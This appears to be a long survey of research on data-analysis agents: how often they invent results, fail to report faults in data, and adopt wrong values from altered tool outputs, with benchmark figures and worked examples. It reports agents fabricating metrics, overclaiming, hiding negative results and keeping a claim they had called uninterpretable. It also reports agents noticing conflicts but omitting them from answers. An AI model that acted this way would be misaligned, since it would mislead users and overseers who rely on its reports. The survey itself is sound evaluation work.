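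The best available figures on how often agents invent results come from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, by Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026). They gave eight combinations of model and harness the same 100 research tasks, from the first idea to the written report. A judge agent then compared each report with the code, data and logs behind it and looked for 45 kinds of failure. It found one of these, invented metrics or tables, in 3 of 100 runs with Claude Opus 4.8, 3 with Claude Sonnet 5 and 36 with Qwen3.7-max. All three models ran in Claude Code, so the harness doesn't explain the difference.

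These findings also come after the fact, from runs where nobody had planted a missing file or a calculation that was bound to fail, so some agents may have had more occasions to invent something than others. The judge's labels are imperfect too. On 50 runs that human experts also examined, the experts agreed with about 85% of the failures the judge reported, and the judge found about 81% of the failures the experts identified. Fei and colleagues give these figures only for all 45 kinds of failure together. Such errors could not easily explain a gap as wide as the one between 3 and 36, but the exact rates are uncertain.

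Agents claimed too much and concealed negative results, a weaker form of the same fault, much more often than they invented data outright. The judge found this in 78.1% of all 800 runs, and it was among the ten most frequent failures for every model, including those that rarely invented data.

In one of these studies, an agent drew a finding from a comparison that showed nothing. The task was to predict how much heating and cooling a building needs, and the agent reported that a simple model had outperformed a neural network by 22.4%. The arithmetic was right, but the neural network had barely learned anything, explaining less than 8% of the variation in the data. The agent noted that such networks typically explain more than 60%, and in the review section of its own report it called the main finding "uninterpretable". However, it did not retrain the network or withdraw the claim, and the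 22.4% figure stayed in the opening of the abstract.

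## Should the agent report faults without being told to look?

An agent can handle bad data sensibly and still leave its user misinformed. Suppose a chain of shops asks for its March sales, and one branch's prices are blank. The agent leaves that branch out and returns £2.4 million, the correct total for the other branches. A manager who sees only this figure may conclude that sales fell in March. One sentence about the missing branch would prevent this mistake and let the manager ask the branch for its prices.

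The fourth view is that the agent should include that sentence even if nobody asked for it. A tester who takes this view gives separate marks for correct figures and for telling the user what was wrong with the data.

An agent may fail to report faults because it can't find them or because it wasn't told to look. In the first case it needs a better model or better tools, but in the second it may need only another line in its instructions. Two of the benchmarks described earlier can't show which explanation is right, because Gu and colleagues listed the types of fault in their prompt and Fa and colleagues told the agent to work around problems with its inputs.

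### The same data with and without a hint

Chen and Arifuzzaman designed DiscRun-Bench to separate the two explanations. It has ten task families, each built on its own data, such as river flows, business loans, Chicago food inspections or online sales. The data in each family contain a fixed set of hazards, such as a measurement that needs converting to another unit or two sources that disagree.

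Ten of the 33 variants, one in each family, describe the task without mentioning any hazard. Most of the other 23 contain a hint. In some families each hint names a single hazard, while in others the variants differ in how strongly they hint and in what the agent should do, such as stop at an error or skip the bad part and report it.

The testers can also run a variant at up to three levels:

| Level | Prompt | Files |
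|---|---|---|
| K1 | "Clean and prepare this data for analysis" | Raw data only |
| K2 | A description of the particular task, with or without a hint | Raw data only |
| K3 | The same as K2 | Raw data with notes, format descriptions and lists of codes |

K2 differs from K1 only in its prompt, and K3 differs from K2 only in having more documentation. The extra documentation did not always help. In a task that combined several sources, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed at K2 but ran out of steps at K3.

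A program compares the agent's data with stored correct values and searches its written answers for keywords that indicate a warning about each hazard. Two rates describe the warnings:

unhinted rate = unnamed hazards reported ÷ all hazards the prompt did not name

hinted rate = required hazards reported ÷ all hazards the variant requires the agent to report

Each run also receives one outcome. A run passes if the data are correct and the agent reported the required hazards, and it is "partial" if only one of these is true. The other outcomes cover invented rows or silent errors, missing answer fields, refusals, and runs that exceed the amount of text the model can process.

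Chen and Arifuzzaman want the outcomes to distinguish an agent that gets the data right but doesn't report the hazards from one that reports them but gets the data wrong. But both count as "partial" under their rule, so readers need the separate rates to tell them apart.

### Reading the rates for one family

The S&P 500 family has three hazards. One is survivorship bias, which arises when an analysis covers only companies that stayed in the index and leaves out those that failed or dropped out. The data may also cover only part of what the user wants, and a source may disappear from the result without notice. Suppose an agent runs the unhinted variant three times, then runs two hinted variants three times each. These numbers are illustrative:

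| Hazard | Reported without a hint | Reported when the prompt names it |
|---|---|---|
| Survivorship bias | 1 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 runs |
| Partial coverage | 3 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 runs |
| Missing source | 1 of 3 runs | Not tested |

Without a hint, the agent reported five of nine possible hazards, an unhinted rate of 56%. When the prompt named survivorship bias, the hinted rate was 100%. Chen and Arifuzzaman measure how much the hint helped by subtracting the unhinted rate from the hinted rate, which gives 44 percentage points here. A large difference suggests that the agent could deal with the hazard but needed a prompt. If both rates were low, the agent probably lacked the ability, and if both were high, it didn't need the hint.

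But this subtraction can mislead when a hint is about only one of several hazards. For the hint about partial coverage, it also gives 100% minus 56%, or 44 points, although the agent had already reported that hazard every time without a hint. For survivorship bias alone, the hint raised the rate from 33% to 100%, a gain of 67 points. It would be fairer to compare the rates for the same hazard with and without the hint.

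A high reporting rate on hinted prompts also doesn't prove that the agent could have found the hazard without the hint. If the prompt mentions survivorship bias, the agent only has to work out what that means for the data and include it in the answer, which is easier than finding the bias unaided in an unfamiliar file.

### A procedure that makes the agent plan

Chen and Arifuzzaman then tested whether a change to the agent's procedure could produce the missing warnings without a hint. They compared Claude Haiku 4.5 in its ordinary harness with the same model in a four-stage procedure called plan-run-verify-resolve:

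1. In the planning stage, the model reads the task and lists the goals, the files it may need and the topics its answer should cover.
2. In the run stage, the agent does the work as usual with this plan in its instructions, but may override the plan if the data contradict it.
3. In the verification stage, a model reviews the submitted answer, and a program checks the format of the files.
4. In the resolve stage, the system accepts the answer, sends corrections back for another attempt, or refers the task to a person.

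The comparison covered 39 combinations of variant and level, with three runs of each. With the procedure, Haiku's overall reporting rate rose from 74% to 90%, and its average task score rose from 0.71 to 0.90. Sonnet 4.6, a larger model, reported 85% of the hazards and scored 0.82 without the procedure.

| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Unhinted rate | Hinted rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harness | 57.1% | 75.9% | 18.8 points |
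| With the procedure | 73.9% | 93.4% | 19.5 points |

With the procedure, Haiku reported almost as many hazards without a hint as it had with a hint but no procedure. Chen and Arifuzzaman conclude that silent failure depends largely on the harness's instructions to the agent. But the procedure helped about as much when the prompt already named the hazard. The gap between the hinted and unhinted rates therefore did not shrink, and the procedure must have fixed something besides the lack of a reminder.

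Part of the improvement came from how the harness read the answers. In 22 of 147 ordinary runs, the grader rejected an otherwise acceptable answer because Haiku had put it inside an extra layer of formatting. The new procedure could read such answers. Chen and Arifuzzaman attribute 57% of the gain in score to planning, 48% to this more tolerant reading and 6% to the retries after verification, while tasks that got worse subtracted about 10%.

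Even these shares are uncertain. Many of the rejected answers were too large to keep, so the researchers could not regrade them all. They estimate that formatting repairs account for between 14% and 71% of the gain in score. They could not measure how much the repairs contributed to the rise in the reporting rate. If the keyword search missed warnings in rejected answers, reading those answers correctly would raise the reporting rate even if the agent had noticed no more faults.

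The verifying model saw the submitted answer and the result of a format check, but it ran no new checks on the data. If an answer didn't mention that half the companies were missing, the verifier had little chance of discovering it. The small contribution from retries therefore doesn't show that agents are bad at finding their own mistakes. Chen and Arifuzzaman suggest letting the verifier run lightweight tests on the output files.

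The experiment's keyword search can also miss a warning phrased in unusual words, or give credit for a sentence that mentions a hazard only to dismiss it. Reporting improved in 16 combinations, stayed roughly the same in 19 and got worse in three, a pattern not easily explained by chance. However, the 39 combinations use only ten datasets, so they are not 39 independent tests.

The main comparison also used only Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini, which are weaker, gained nothing from the procedure. Flash-Lite stopped early in the ordinary harness and went off track when it had a plan, while GPT-4o-mini filled its context with tool output before it could submit a proper answer. Nobody tested whether Sonnet would benefit.

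Finally, the procedure includes prompts about hazards, so a user who relies on it is asking the agent to look, if only in general terms. The prompts also share vocabulary with some of the tasks, although the improvement was still 12.5 to 16.5 points when the researchers excluded those tasks. The experiment shows that a general request can help, but an agent that reports faults under this procedure may not report them without it.

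### Asked and unasked in other tasks

Earlier evidence from mathematics shows a much wider gap. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, put errors into 1,200 problems. One problem gives the share of German books in a library as 10% and later as 20%. The models received each problem both with and without an instruction to check it for errors.

The 15 models reported between 4% and 41% of the errors without the instruction and between 54% and 78% with it. o4-mini improved the most, from 4.0% to 74.2%, while GPT-4.1 went from 28.2% to 73.2%. Most of the models could evidently find many errors that they didn't report unprompted. Some reasoning models identified a contradiction while working on the problem but left it out of the answer. The test didn't include sound problems with the same instruction, so it doesn't measure how often the instruction caused false alarms.

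A model can read a whole maths problem at once, but a data agent has to run code to find most faults. Being told to look for errors may therefore help a data agent less than it helps a model reading a maths problem, because the agent still has to work out which check to run.

In Ma and colleagues' Data Agent Benchmark, two agents did not start the search needed to find errors in a government spending dataset unless they were given a hint about the problem. The errors were in the column that links two tables and could only be resolved row by row. With the hint, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 53.5 tool calls per attempt and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 48.9. Without it, they averaged 39.4 and 22.7, never discovered the errors, and returned wrong answers. Across the whole benchmark, however, hints had little effect on accuracy. The benchmark scores answers, so its results can't show whether hints also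 led to more warnings.

Results from recommendation tasks suggest that models have more trouble noticing a flaw than responding to it. The 11 models tested in *RPCBench* (2026), including GPT-5.5, noticed an average of 51.5% of the flawed premises in users' requests without being told to look, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, noticed 60.0%. Once a model noticed a flaw, it could usually locate it and choose a suitable response.

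With RADAR's damaged tables, by contrast, Zhang, Fan and colleagues found that pointing out the faulty cells helped only a little, because the agents often chose the wrong repair. The two results are compatible, since an agent can warn a user about a bad price without knowing the correct one.

### Noticing a fault and mentioning it

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, isolated the step from noticing to reporting. Shin wrote 64 short descriptions of chest scans. Each included a small growth in the lung and an unrelated emergency, such as a collapsed lung. A model received the same description with different instructions, one asking for all important findings and another asking for a detailed assessment of the growth. Shin defines the gap for model *m* and item *i* as

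*IG*ₘ,ᵢ = *R*ₘ,ᵢ(open) − *R*ₘ,ᵢ(task)

Here *R* is 1 if the model reports the emergency and 0 if it doesn't. The calculation includes only emergencies the model reported under the open instruction, so a lack of ability can't widen the gap. If a model reports 20 emergencies under the open instruction and five of the same 20 under the narrow one, the gap is 75%.

All four models in this test reported nearly every emergency when asked for all findings. When asked only about the growth, Haiku 4.5 reported 53% of them, Sonnet 4.6 48%, GPT-4o 8% and GPT-4o-mini 9%. Each emergency was written in the text, so the models didn't have to discover it. A data agent could similarly see a column of blank prices and fail to mention it in a report about something else.

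In another test, adding a single narrow question about the growth reduced reports of the emergency from 100% to almost none, and the average reply shrank from 1,770 to 189 characters. With two or three narrow questions, replies became longer and the Anthropic models mentioned the emergency more often, but the OpenAI models did not. Benchmarks that require a bare number may therefore discourage the warnings that testers want to see.

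The user asked about the growth without knowing about the collapsed lung, so the narrow question isn't evidence that the user wanted the emergency left out. The same applies to a manager who asks for a sales total without knowing that a branch is missing from the data. Shin accepts the objection that a model that assesses only the growth is following its instructions, but argues that this makes the problem worse, because a more obedient model will follow a badly framed request more completely.

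People make similar omissions. In *Jurassic Mark* (2021), people who had to concentrate on some of the points in a chart often missed a dinosaur formed by the other points, while people without this task consistently saw it.

Some newer models report far more without being asked. On 24 of Shin's scan descriptions, Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned the emergency in 96% of cases even when the instructions explicitly forbade it. GPT-5 never mentioned it when asked only about the growth, although only nine cases produced usable comparisons. Anthropic uses unprompted warnings to promote its models. According to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 4.8 With Gains in Coding and Honesty* (2026), Anthropic found Opus 4.8 about four times less likely than its predecessor to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned. That result concerns code the model wrote, not data it received, but it suggests that a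 developer can change this behaviour without relying on users to write better prompts.

Explicit instructions can also help when the problem is in the question or an image. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), models often noted in their written reasoning that an instruction conflicted with an image, but did not mention it in their answers. When required to ask a clarifying question, o3 and GPT-4o exceeded 94% accuracy. This rule would be a nuisance in everyday use if it also applied to valid inputs, because users would have to answer a question every time.

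### Current models can find faults when asked

*SleuthBench* provides the best evidence on what newer data-analysis agents can find. It uses 1,000-row tables on subjects such as bike rentals, house prices, road traffic and a steel plant's energy use. Fourteen small programs, called injectors, edit the tables to create the patterns for 17 types of question. Eight types concern data quality, and nine concern how the columns, or features, affect an outcome such as the number of bikes rented.

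An injector first plants a pattern in a table and records the change. It might replace some categories with "Unknown", or corrupt some outcomes and add a column that marks the affected rows. A separate validator then measures the edited table to confirm that the pattern is detectable and that no competing pattern makes the answer ambiguous. Finally, another program calculates the correct answer from the accepted table.

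For example, an injector might make bike rentals peak at a moderate temperature and fall on either side. The validator sorts the rows by temperature into five equal groups and calculates the average rentals in each. The planted peak must fall within the group with the highest average, and the averages must clearly rise and then fall. If the original data obscure the pattern, the validator rejects the table. An agent that doesn't report the pattern in an accepted table has therefore missed something that was in the data.

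Six models answered 140 questions each, using Python to examine the tables:

| Model | Data quality | Effects on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 71.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85.5% | 51.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.5% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.2% | 29.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.9% | 34.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.6% | 18.8% |
| All six | 83.8% | 41.9% |

The models were much better at finding data faults than at working out how the features affected the outcome. Giving them ready-made statistics and charts raised their average score on questions about feature effects from 41.9% to 68.0%, but barely changed their score on data quality. This suggests that the agents struggled to choose among many possible relationships and methods, while the data-quality questions required much less searching.

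Those questions leave the agent little to search for because they tell it what kind of fault to find. One names a column and asks which of its labels stands for missing or unknown values. Another states that a yes-or-no column marks records for review and asks which column that is. Even the most open wording, which asks whether any label in a column needs attention, tells the agent where to look.

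An agent can also give the right answer without recognising the fault. In one type of question, the injector moves rows with unusually high or low outcomes into a category that acts as a hidden code for missing data. The business version asks only which category has unusual outcomes. An agent can find that category by comparing averages, without realising that it represents missing values.

The two groups of questions also overlap in what they test. One injector shuffles a single column, whereas Rewolinski and colleagues shuffled every column in their test. *SleuthBench* then asks which feature is useless for predicting the outcome. It counts this as a question about effects, although a user might consider a shuffled column a serious data fault. The 83.8% figure therefore covers only some data faults.

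The 83.8% also doesn't measure how often an agent would give a warning unasked. The system prompt tells the agent to "return ONLY the answer", and the grading gives no credit for extra warnings, so an agent that noticed a second problem would have no reason to mention it. Every table contains the pattern the question asks about, so the test also doesn't measure how often the agents would wrongly find a fault in sound data.

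### Finding a fault and carrying on

An agent may check its data correctly and still not use the result. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 recent models on industrial analyses in which each step depends on earlier checks. For instance, an agent has to confirm that the measuring instrument is reliable before comparing products. If more than 30% of the variation in the readings comes from the instrument, they can't support the comparison.

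In 272 decisions, the check failed and the agent correctly reported the check's value, but in 201 of them (74%) the agent still took the wrong route. In 174 of those 201, the failed check appears in the record before the analysis it ruled out, so the agent already had the evidence and did not need a hint to find it.

Permission to stop helped some agents. When the instructions stated that a justified stop counted as completing the task, GPT-6 Astra's rate of correct decisions after a failed check rose from 23% to 79%, though it also made more mistakes when it should have continued. The other 12 models stayed below 50%. In a smaller follow-up, a DeepSeek model made the right decision 19% of the time with permission to stop and 44% when the instructions stated the rules for continuing. A prompt's effect may therefore depend on both what it tells the agent and which model is used.

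### An experiment that would separate the explanations

*SleuthBench* shows that current models can find most of its data faults when the question identifies the kind of fault. DiscRun-Bench shows that an older model reported more hazards when a hint named them or when its procedure required it to plan. Models therefore leave some faults unreported even though they are able to find them, but neither benchmark measures how often current models fail to report faults when nobody asks about them.

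A direct test would give current models the same planted faults with and without an instruction to look for them. Comparing Haiku's unhinted rate of 57.1% with the 83.8% in *SleuthBench* can't replace this test, because the models, faults and grading all differ. The *SleuthBench* tables would be suitable because the benchmark's validator has already confirmed that their faults are detectable. The agent would answer an ordinary question that depends on the damaged data, and could write a short report instead of giving only a value.

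Each model would receive the task in three forms. One would contain only the ordinary question, another would add a general request to report any problems in the data, and the last would ask about the particular fault. With 100 planted faults, the results might look like one of these illustrative patterns:

| Faults reported, out of 100 | Unasked | Asked to check the data | Asked about the particular fault |
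|---|---|---|---|
| Agent needs a reminder | 30 | 80 | 84 |
| Agent has trouble searching | 30 | 35 | 84 |
| Agent reports faults anyway | 80 | 82 | 84 |

The first two agents both go from 30 to 84 between the unasked and fully specified forms, so only the general request distinguishes them. The first agent needs only a standing instruction to check its data, while the second needs better ways to search for faults.

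The tester should also compare the same faults across all three forms, as Shin did with the scan descriptions, and run each form on clean controls. If the agent doesn't report a fault when it hasn't been asked to look for any, the tester could check the transcript to see whether it never ran a relevant check or saw the fault and left it out.

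## Fifth view: what counts is whether bad evidence ends up in the answer

On this view, the tester should follow a bad value from the moment the agent first sees it to the conclusion, and the agent fails if the value ends up there. A test that only counts checks would pass an agent that checks a suspicious number but still reports it, leaving the user with a wrong answer. If the test counts warnings instead, it would fail an agent that found better evidence and answered correctly without warning anyone.

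In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) found that models often notice a problem and still use the bad value. They gave 14 models tools such as web search and a program that runs code, and altered what the tools returned. They could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models. When these models reported an altered calculation, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88–96% of runs and contained the correct value in 64–73%. Across the search and code tasks, only 4.2% of the answers that used altered content included a warning to the user.

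### An intact table behind an altered output

ToxicBench applies this view to data analysis. In one task, the agent has to find the store with the highest revenue, which is Store B, with $450,000 in the source table. The agent's tool reads the table correctly, but a proxy, the software between the agent and its tools, swaps the store labels before the agent sees the result. The agent reads that Store A earned $450,000 and gets no error message. Checking that the amount is positive or within the usual range won't reveal the swap, because the amount is correct. The agent has to go back to the source rows and check which store earned that amount.

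When the source file is damaged, a wrong answer may come from a correct analysis of bad data. Here the table still contains the right answer, so the agent can find it by looking.

The proxy may change the numbers by multiplying a total by a fixed factor, using the wrong denominator in a rate, or ignoring a filter. Or it may leave the numbers alone and change what they mean by swapping the treatment and control groups of an experiment, exchanging the meanings of two columns, supplying an outdated data dictionary, or returning text excerpts that support a wrong conclusion.

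To check that the alterations could reach an agent and change the answer, the researchers ran scripted tool calls, without a language model, on the 131 tasks they had kept. In 119 tasks, the altered output arrived in a usable form and changed the conclusion. In all 119, a script could recover the right answer from the raw rows when the proxy altered only one output. In ten others, the number the proxy was supposed to change did not appear in the output in the expected form. The remaining two produced ambiguous output.

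The researchers also audited their own test. Seven of the 60 stored answers to the numerical tasks were wrong, and two questions had no single right answer, so they corrected the seven answers and dropped the two questions. They then examined 3,319 alterations from past runs and flagged 204, because the rule for reversing a number's sign had picked the first number in the output instead of the answer. Some of the flagged alterations changed nothing, such as turning 0 into −0. Excluding all 204 changed the main adoption rates by less than three percentage points.

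### The measures, worked on ten invented runs

Imagine that an agent answers the store question ten times while the proxy tries to swap the labels:

| Run | Altered output reached the agent? | Agent reported an anomaly? | Agent made a fresh check? | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | No | No | No | Store B (right) |
| 3, 4 | Yes | No | No | Store A (planted) |
| 5, 6 | Yes | No | Yes | Store B (right) |
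| 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Store B (right) |
| 8 | Yes | No | Yes | Store A (planted) |
| 9 | Yes | Yes | No | Store A (planted) |
| 10 | Yes | No | No | Store B (right) |

A fresh check is a new action, such as adding up the rows again, that the agent takes after the altered output and that produces relevant evidence. Writing "verified" doesn't count. An anomaly report has to appear in the final response and name a specific problem, so a general remark that results may contain errors doesn't count either.

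ToxicBench divides the first two measures below by all runs, and the other six by the eight runs that the altered output reached:

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Right final answer | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Delivery | Altered output reached the agent | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Anomaly reported | Final response names a specific problem | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Fresh check made | New relevant evidence after the altered output | 4 of 8 (50%) |
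| Recovery | Right answer after a report or a fresh check | 3 of 8 (37.5%) |
| Adoption | Final answer matches the planted one | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Adoption without any check | Planted answer, with neither a report nor a fresh check | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Adoption despite a check | Planted answer after a fresh check | 1 of 8 (12.5%) |

The last two rows add up to three adoptions, not four. In run 9, the agent said that the store label looked wrong but gave it as the answer anyway, without checking again. Run 10 counts as a success but not as a recovery, because the agent might have printed the rows before it saw the altered output and relied on them.

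Runs 5 and 6 pass here, but they would fail a test that requires a warning. The success rate also depends on how often the agent receives the altered output. This agent was right in 60% of all runs but in only half of the runs where it received the altered output, so an agent can look more robust just because it rarely calls the tool that the proxy targets.

### How far success falls

The largest comparison used GPT-5.4-mini on 118 tasks in three harnesses (LangGraph, smolagents and AutoGen). Each task had a clean run and a run with one altered output.

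| Harness | Success, clean | Success, altered | Fall | Delivery | Recovery | Adoption without any check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 32 points | 86% | 33% | 38% |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 39 points | 74% | 15% | 53% |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 26 points | 86% | 32% | 27% |

Success fell furthest in smolagents, even though the altered output reached the agent least often there.

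The researchers ran smaller sets of tasks on two more models. On 34 numerical tasks, averaged over the three harnesses, GPT-5.4-mini fell from 99% to 49%, Qwen3.6-35B from 86% to 53%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 99% to 78%. On 24 tasks where the proxy changed meanings, GPT-5.4-mini fell from 100% to 65%, Qwen from 100% to 67%, and Claude from 94% to 85%. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude fell less on these tasks than on the numerical ones, while Qwen fell about the same amount.

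No harness was safest for everything. With altered numbers, GPT-5.4-mini answered 32% of the tasks correctly in LangGraph and 62% in smolagents. With altered meanings, it answered 79% correctly in LangGraph and 46% in smolagents. A developer who tested only one kind of alteration could choose the wrong harness for the other.

More capable models also adopt bad evidence. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on web searches that returned a plausible but false claim, and each model adopted the claim about half the time. Adopting a search result is sometimes reasonable, because people use search when memory may be out of date. But the models also adopted the false claim for 33–40% of the questions they had answered correctly without searching.

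A program scores ToxicBench by reading each final answer. Two people independently labelled 200 transcripts and agreed on every one. The program matched their judgment of success in 192 cases (96%), and in the other eight it rejected a correct answer. It was much worse at recognising anomaly reports. In an earlier set of 120 transcripts, it found only 3% of the reports that people had found. Some runs it counts as adoption without any check may therefore contain a warning it missed.

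### Why a second attempt is a strong comparison

If an agent does better after being told to check its work, the instruction may have helped, or the extra try alone may explain the improvement. ToxicBench's main tests make these explanations hard to tell apart because the proxy alters only the first suitable output, so every later call returns the true result whether or not the agent has detected a problem.

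The researchers therefore compared four procedures on the 118 tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 in LangGraph:

| Procedure | Success, altered | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% | 17 seconds |
| Two separate attempts, keeping the second answer | 100% | 36 seconds |
| Second attempt must check the first answer | 90% | 34 seconds |
| The same, with a checklist in both attempts | 97% | 40 seconds |

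In the plain second attempt, the agent did not see its first answer and was not told to verify anything, yet it did at least as well as in the procedures that required a check. Giving the agent its first answer may have anchored it to the mistake. But part of the third procedure's low score comes from the scoring program. On the 20 tasks that people also judged, this procedure scored 80% by the program and 100% by the people.

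The same doubt applies to a more encouraging result from mathematics. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) altered one calculator or algebra result per run. Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 72%, and a compulsory review before the final answer brought it back to 100%. But in 11 of the 55 reviewed runs across both tested models, the agent repeated the same call and received the true value. The problems were also easy enough to solve without a tool. Agents used the review far less when it was optional, calling one of the two optional checkers in only 7 of 54 runs.

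Another ToxicBench experiment controlled what evidence the agent received the second time. It used 24 questions about three public tables (penguins, cars and hourly bike rentals), and each tool result contained the answer in three formats. Haiku 4.5 got no questions right when the proxy altered all three formats, but got 20 right when the proxy altered only one. A test that leaves a correct copy in the output can therefore make an agent look much more robust than it is.

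The agent then tried again, either from scratch or by reviewing its first transcript, and had to look at a new result. When that result was correct, the agent succeeded in 48 of 48 attempts from scratch and 47 of 48 reviews, but when it was also altered, the agent never succeeded. The instructions had warned that tool outputs might be inaccurate. The agent could have calculated an average from an unaltered sum and count, but it did not successfully run any such alternative query after seeing a second altered result.

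### When later checks are altered too

A broken tool may give the same wrong result every time. To imitate this, the researchers let the proxy alter each suitable output with a probability of 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. At each probability, they ran the three procedures with two attempts on all 131 tasks, for a total of 1,572 runs. In 101 of them, the agent made a fresh check and still gave the planted answer.

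In 78 of these 101 runs, the agent had no good evidence to ignore, because every relevant check had also returned altered data. In the other 23, at least one check was unaltered, but the scoring program could find the right answer in the check's output in only one case. Most of these agents had checked again with the same unreliable tool and found what seemed to be confirmation.

When the proxy altered every suitable output, the program found no case in which an altered output was adopted without any check. A report that gave only this measure would have shown a perfect result, even though all three procedures still produced planted answers. More checking won't fix this unless the agent can reach a source that doesn't share the fault. None of the ToxicBench tasks offers a separate source, so no check would catch an error in the table itself.

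It also matters when an agent sees contrary evidence. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with an airline booking tool that reported a successful change but left the reservation as it was. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent relied on the false report. It had seen evidence against the report before relying on it in 17 of those runs, saw it only afterwards in 27, and never saw it in 57. Only the 17 runs in which the agent saw the evidence first can show an agent disregarding it.

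In 14 of those 17 runs, the agent still endorsed the false report at the end. Of the 27 agents that saw the evidence late, 26 no longer endorsed it. A test that checks only the last message would not count these 26 as adopting the false report, although they had already relied on it. This is why He and colleagues separate preventing an error, withdrawing it later, and undoing what the agent did in the meantime. Withdrawal may be enough for a sales report that nobody has read yet, but not for an order that the agent has already placed.

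### Outdated, contradictory, irrelevant and empty outputs

Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, cover a wider range of tool faults. Their software records an agent's run with working tools, then replays it with one tool response changed. The developer can add a fix and run the agent against exactly the same fault again. The package contains 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 kinds of fault, in three categories:

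- Execution faults include timeouts and refused permissions.
- Data-quality faults are outdated values, contradictory values, answers to a different question, and empty results with no error.
- Security faults include hidden instructions in a tool's output.

They tested four models, one of them in two harnesses:

| Agent | Execution (of 40) | Data quality (of 40) | Security (of 40) | Total (of 120) |
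|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, first harness | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, second harness | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

Data quality was the weakest category for all five configurations. In one scenario, a user asks for India's most recent population figure. The tool normally returns about 1.43 billion, for 2024, but the tester replaces this with 1.21 billion, from the 2011 census. The tool's response includes the year. Llama and both Gemini configurations presented the census figure as current. DeepSeek pointed out that it was old and added the 2024 estimate, and GPT-4.1 mini answered with the 2024 figure.

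Mazumder and Lia use a slightly different standard from ToxicBench. For example, when two tools contradict each other, the agent must acknowledge the conflict rather than simply pick one value. An agent that silently picked the right value would succeed in ToxicBench but fail by their standard. Some of the low data-quality scores may therefore come from missing warnings rather than wrong answers.

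Repeating a failed call helped with only some faults. For Llama, automatic retries raised the pass rate on timeouts from three to ten out of ten. The pass rate on outdated data went from four to three out of ten, which is probably random variation. An outdated value produces no error, so it doesn't trigger a retry.

Comparisons between the categories are less reliable than they look in the table. Mazumder and Lia wrote all the data-quality scenarios themselves but adapted most of the execution scenarios from another benchmark, so the data-quality scenarios may simply be harder. Mazumder and Lia describe their findings as a hypothesis.

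*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) avoided this problem by planting visible errors and plausible wrong values in the same 24 tasks. Six models treated the result as a problem in 91% of runs with a visible error and 59% of runs with a wrong value. They also did so in 27% of runs where the call had worked, so part of the 59% may be objections they would have raised anyway.

Kraishan's results also show why a tester has to check the answer itself. The simulated environment, such as a file system or a trading account, ended in the expected state about as often after a wrong value (60%) as after a clean run (63%). A wrong value that the agent only reads can change what it tells the user without changing the environment.

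### From tables of a dozen rows to real work

ToxicBench's main numerical tables have 4 to 12 rows, and the tables for altered meanings have 3 to 6. An agent that prints such a table can find the right store by reading it. With 50,000 rows, it would have to run another calculation, whose result might be wrong too. The small tables therefore probably make recovery easier than it would be in practice.

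In another respect, the test is harsher than ordinary work, because the testers chose each alteration to change the conclusion, whereas many real errors would not. The falls of 26–39 points describe what happens when a harmful error occurs, but do not measure how often users should expect one.

The public-table experiment gives some evidence about the effect of table size. When the proxy altered every copy, the agent gave no right answers for either the table of 344 penguins or the table of 17,379 hours of bike rentals. But the testers set the agent's first tool call in advance, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent would explore a large table by itself.

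Tests closer to commercial use gave similar results. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used nine e-commerce workflows that a company already ran, with inputs from production logs. At each of 167 points, it tested three versions of the history so far, one containing a correct value, one a plausible wrong value and one an open failure. Every model continued from the same point, so none could avoid the fault by choosing another tool. Across ten models, the wrong values cut success roughly in half and did more harm than open failures. Adding a checker made agents notice errors and fetch the data again more often, but raised success only slightly.

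The faults in that test were still planted. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) ran a detector over real tool responses marked as successful. Some lacked the expected data, as when a request for coin prices got an empty reply, and others contained an error message. Most of the detector's alarms were for extra fields, which may be harmless. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) audited 15 scientific tools and found that missing data or fields were the most common problem, with 38 cases, compared with five in which the agent misread what it received.

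*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) measured what agents do with such natural faults. One commercial service for finding business contacts returned 28,417 people for the job level "vp" at companies of a certain size, and none for "vice_president". It gave no error, so it looked as if no such people existed. Twelve models tested on services that behaved like this detected the failure in 12% of cases and never repaired it. In 41% of cases they wrongly told the user that nothing existed, and in 12% they invented a figure. The researchers chose search fields that accepted only certain terms, not all of them published, so these rates don't show how common such failures are in everyday use.

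## Could the agent have seen the fault?

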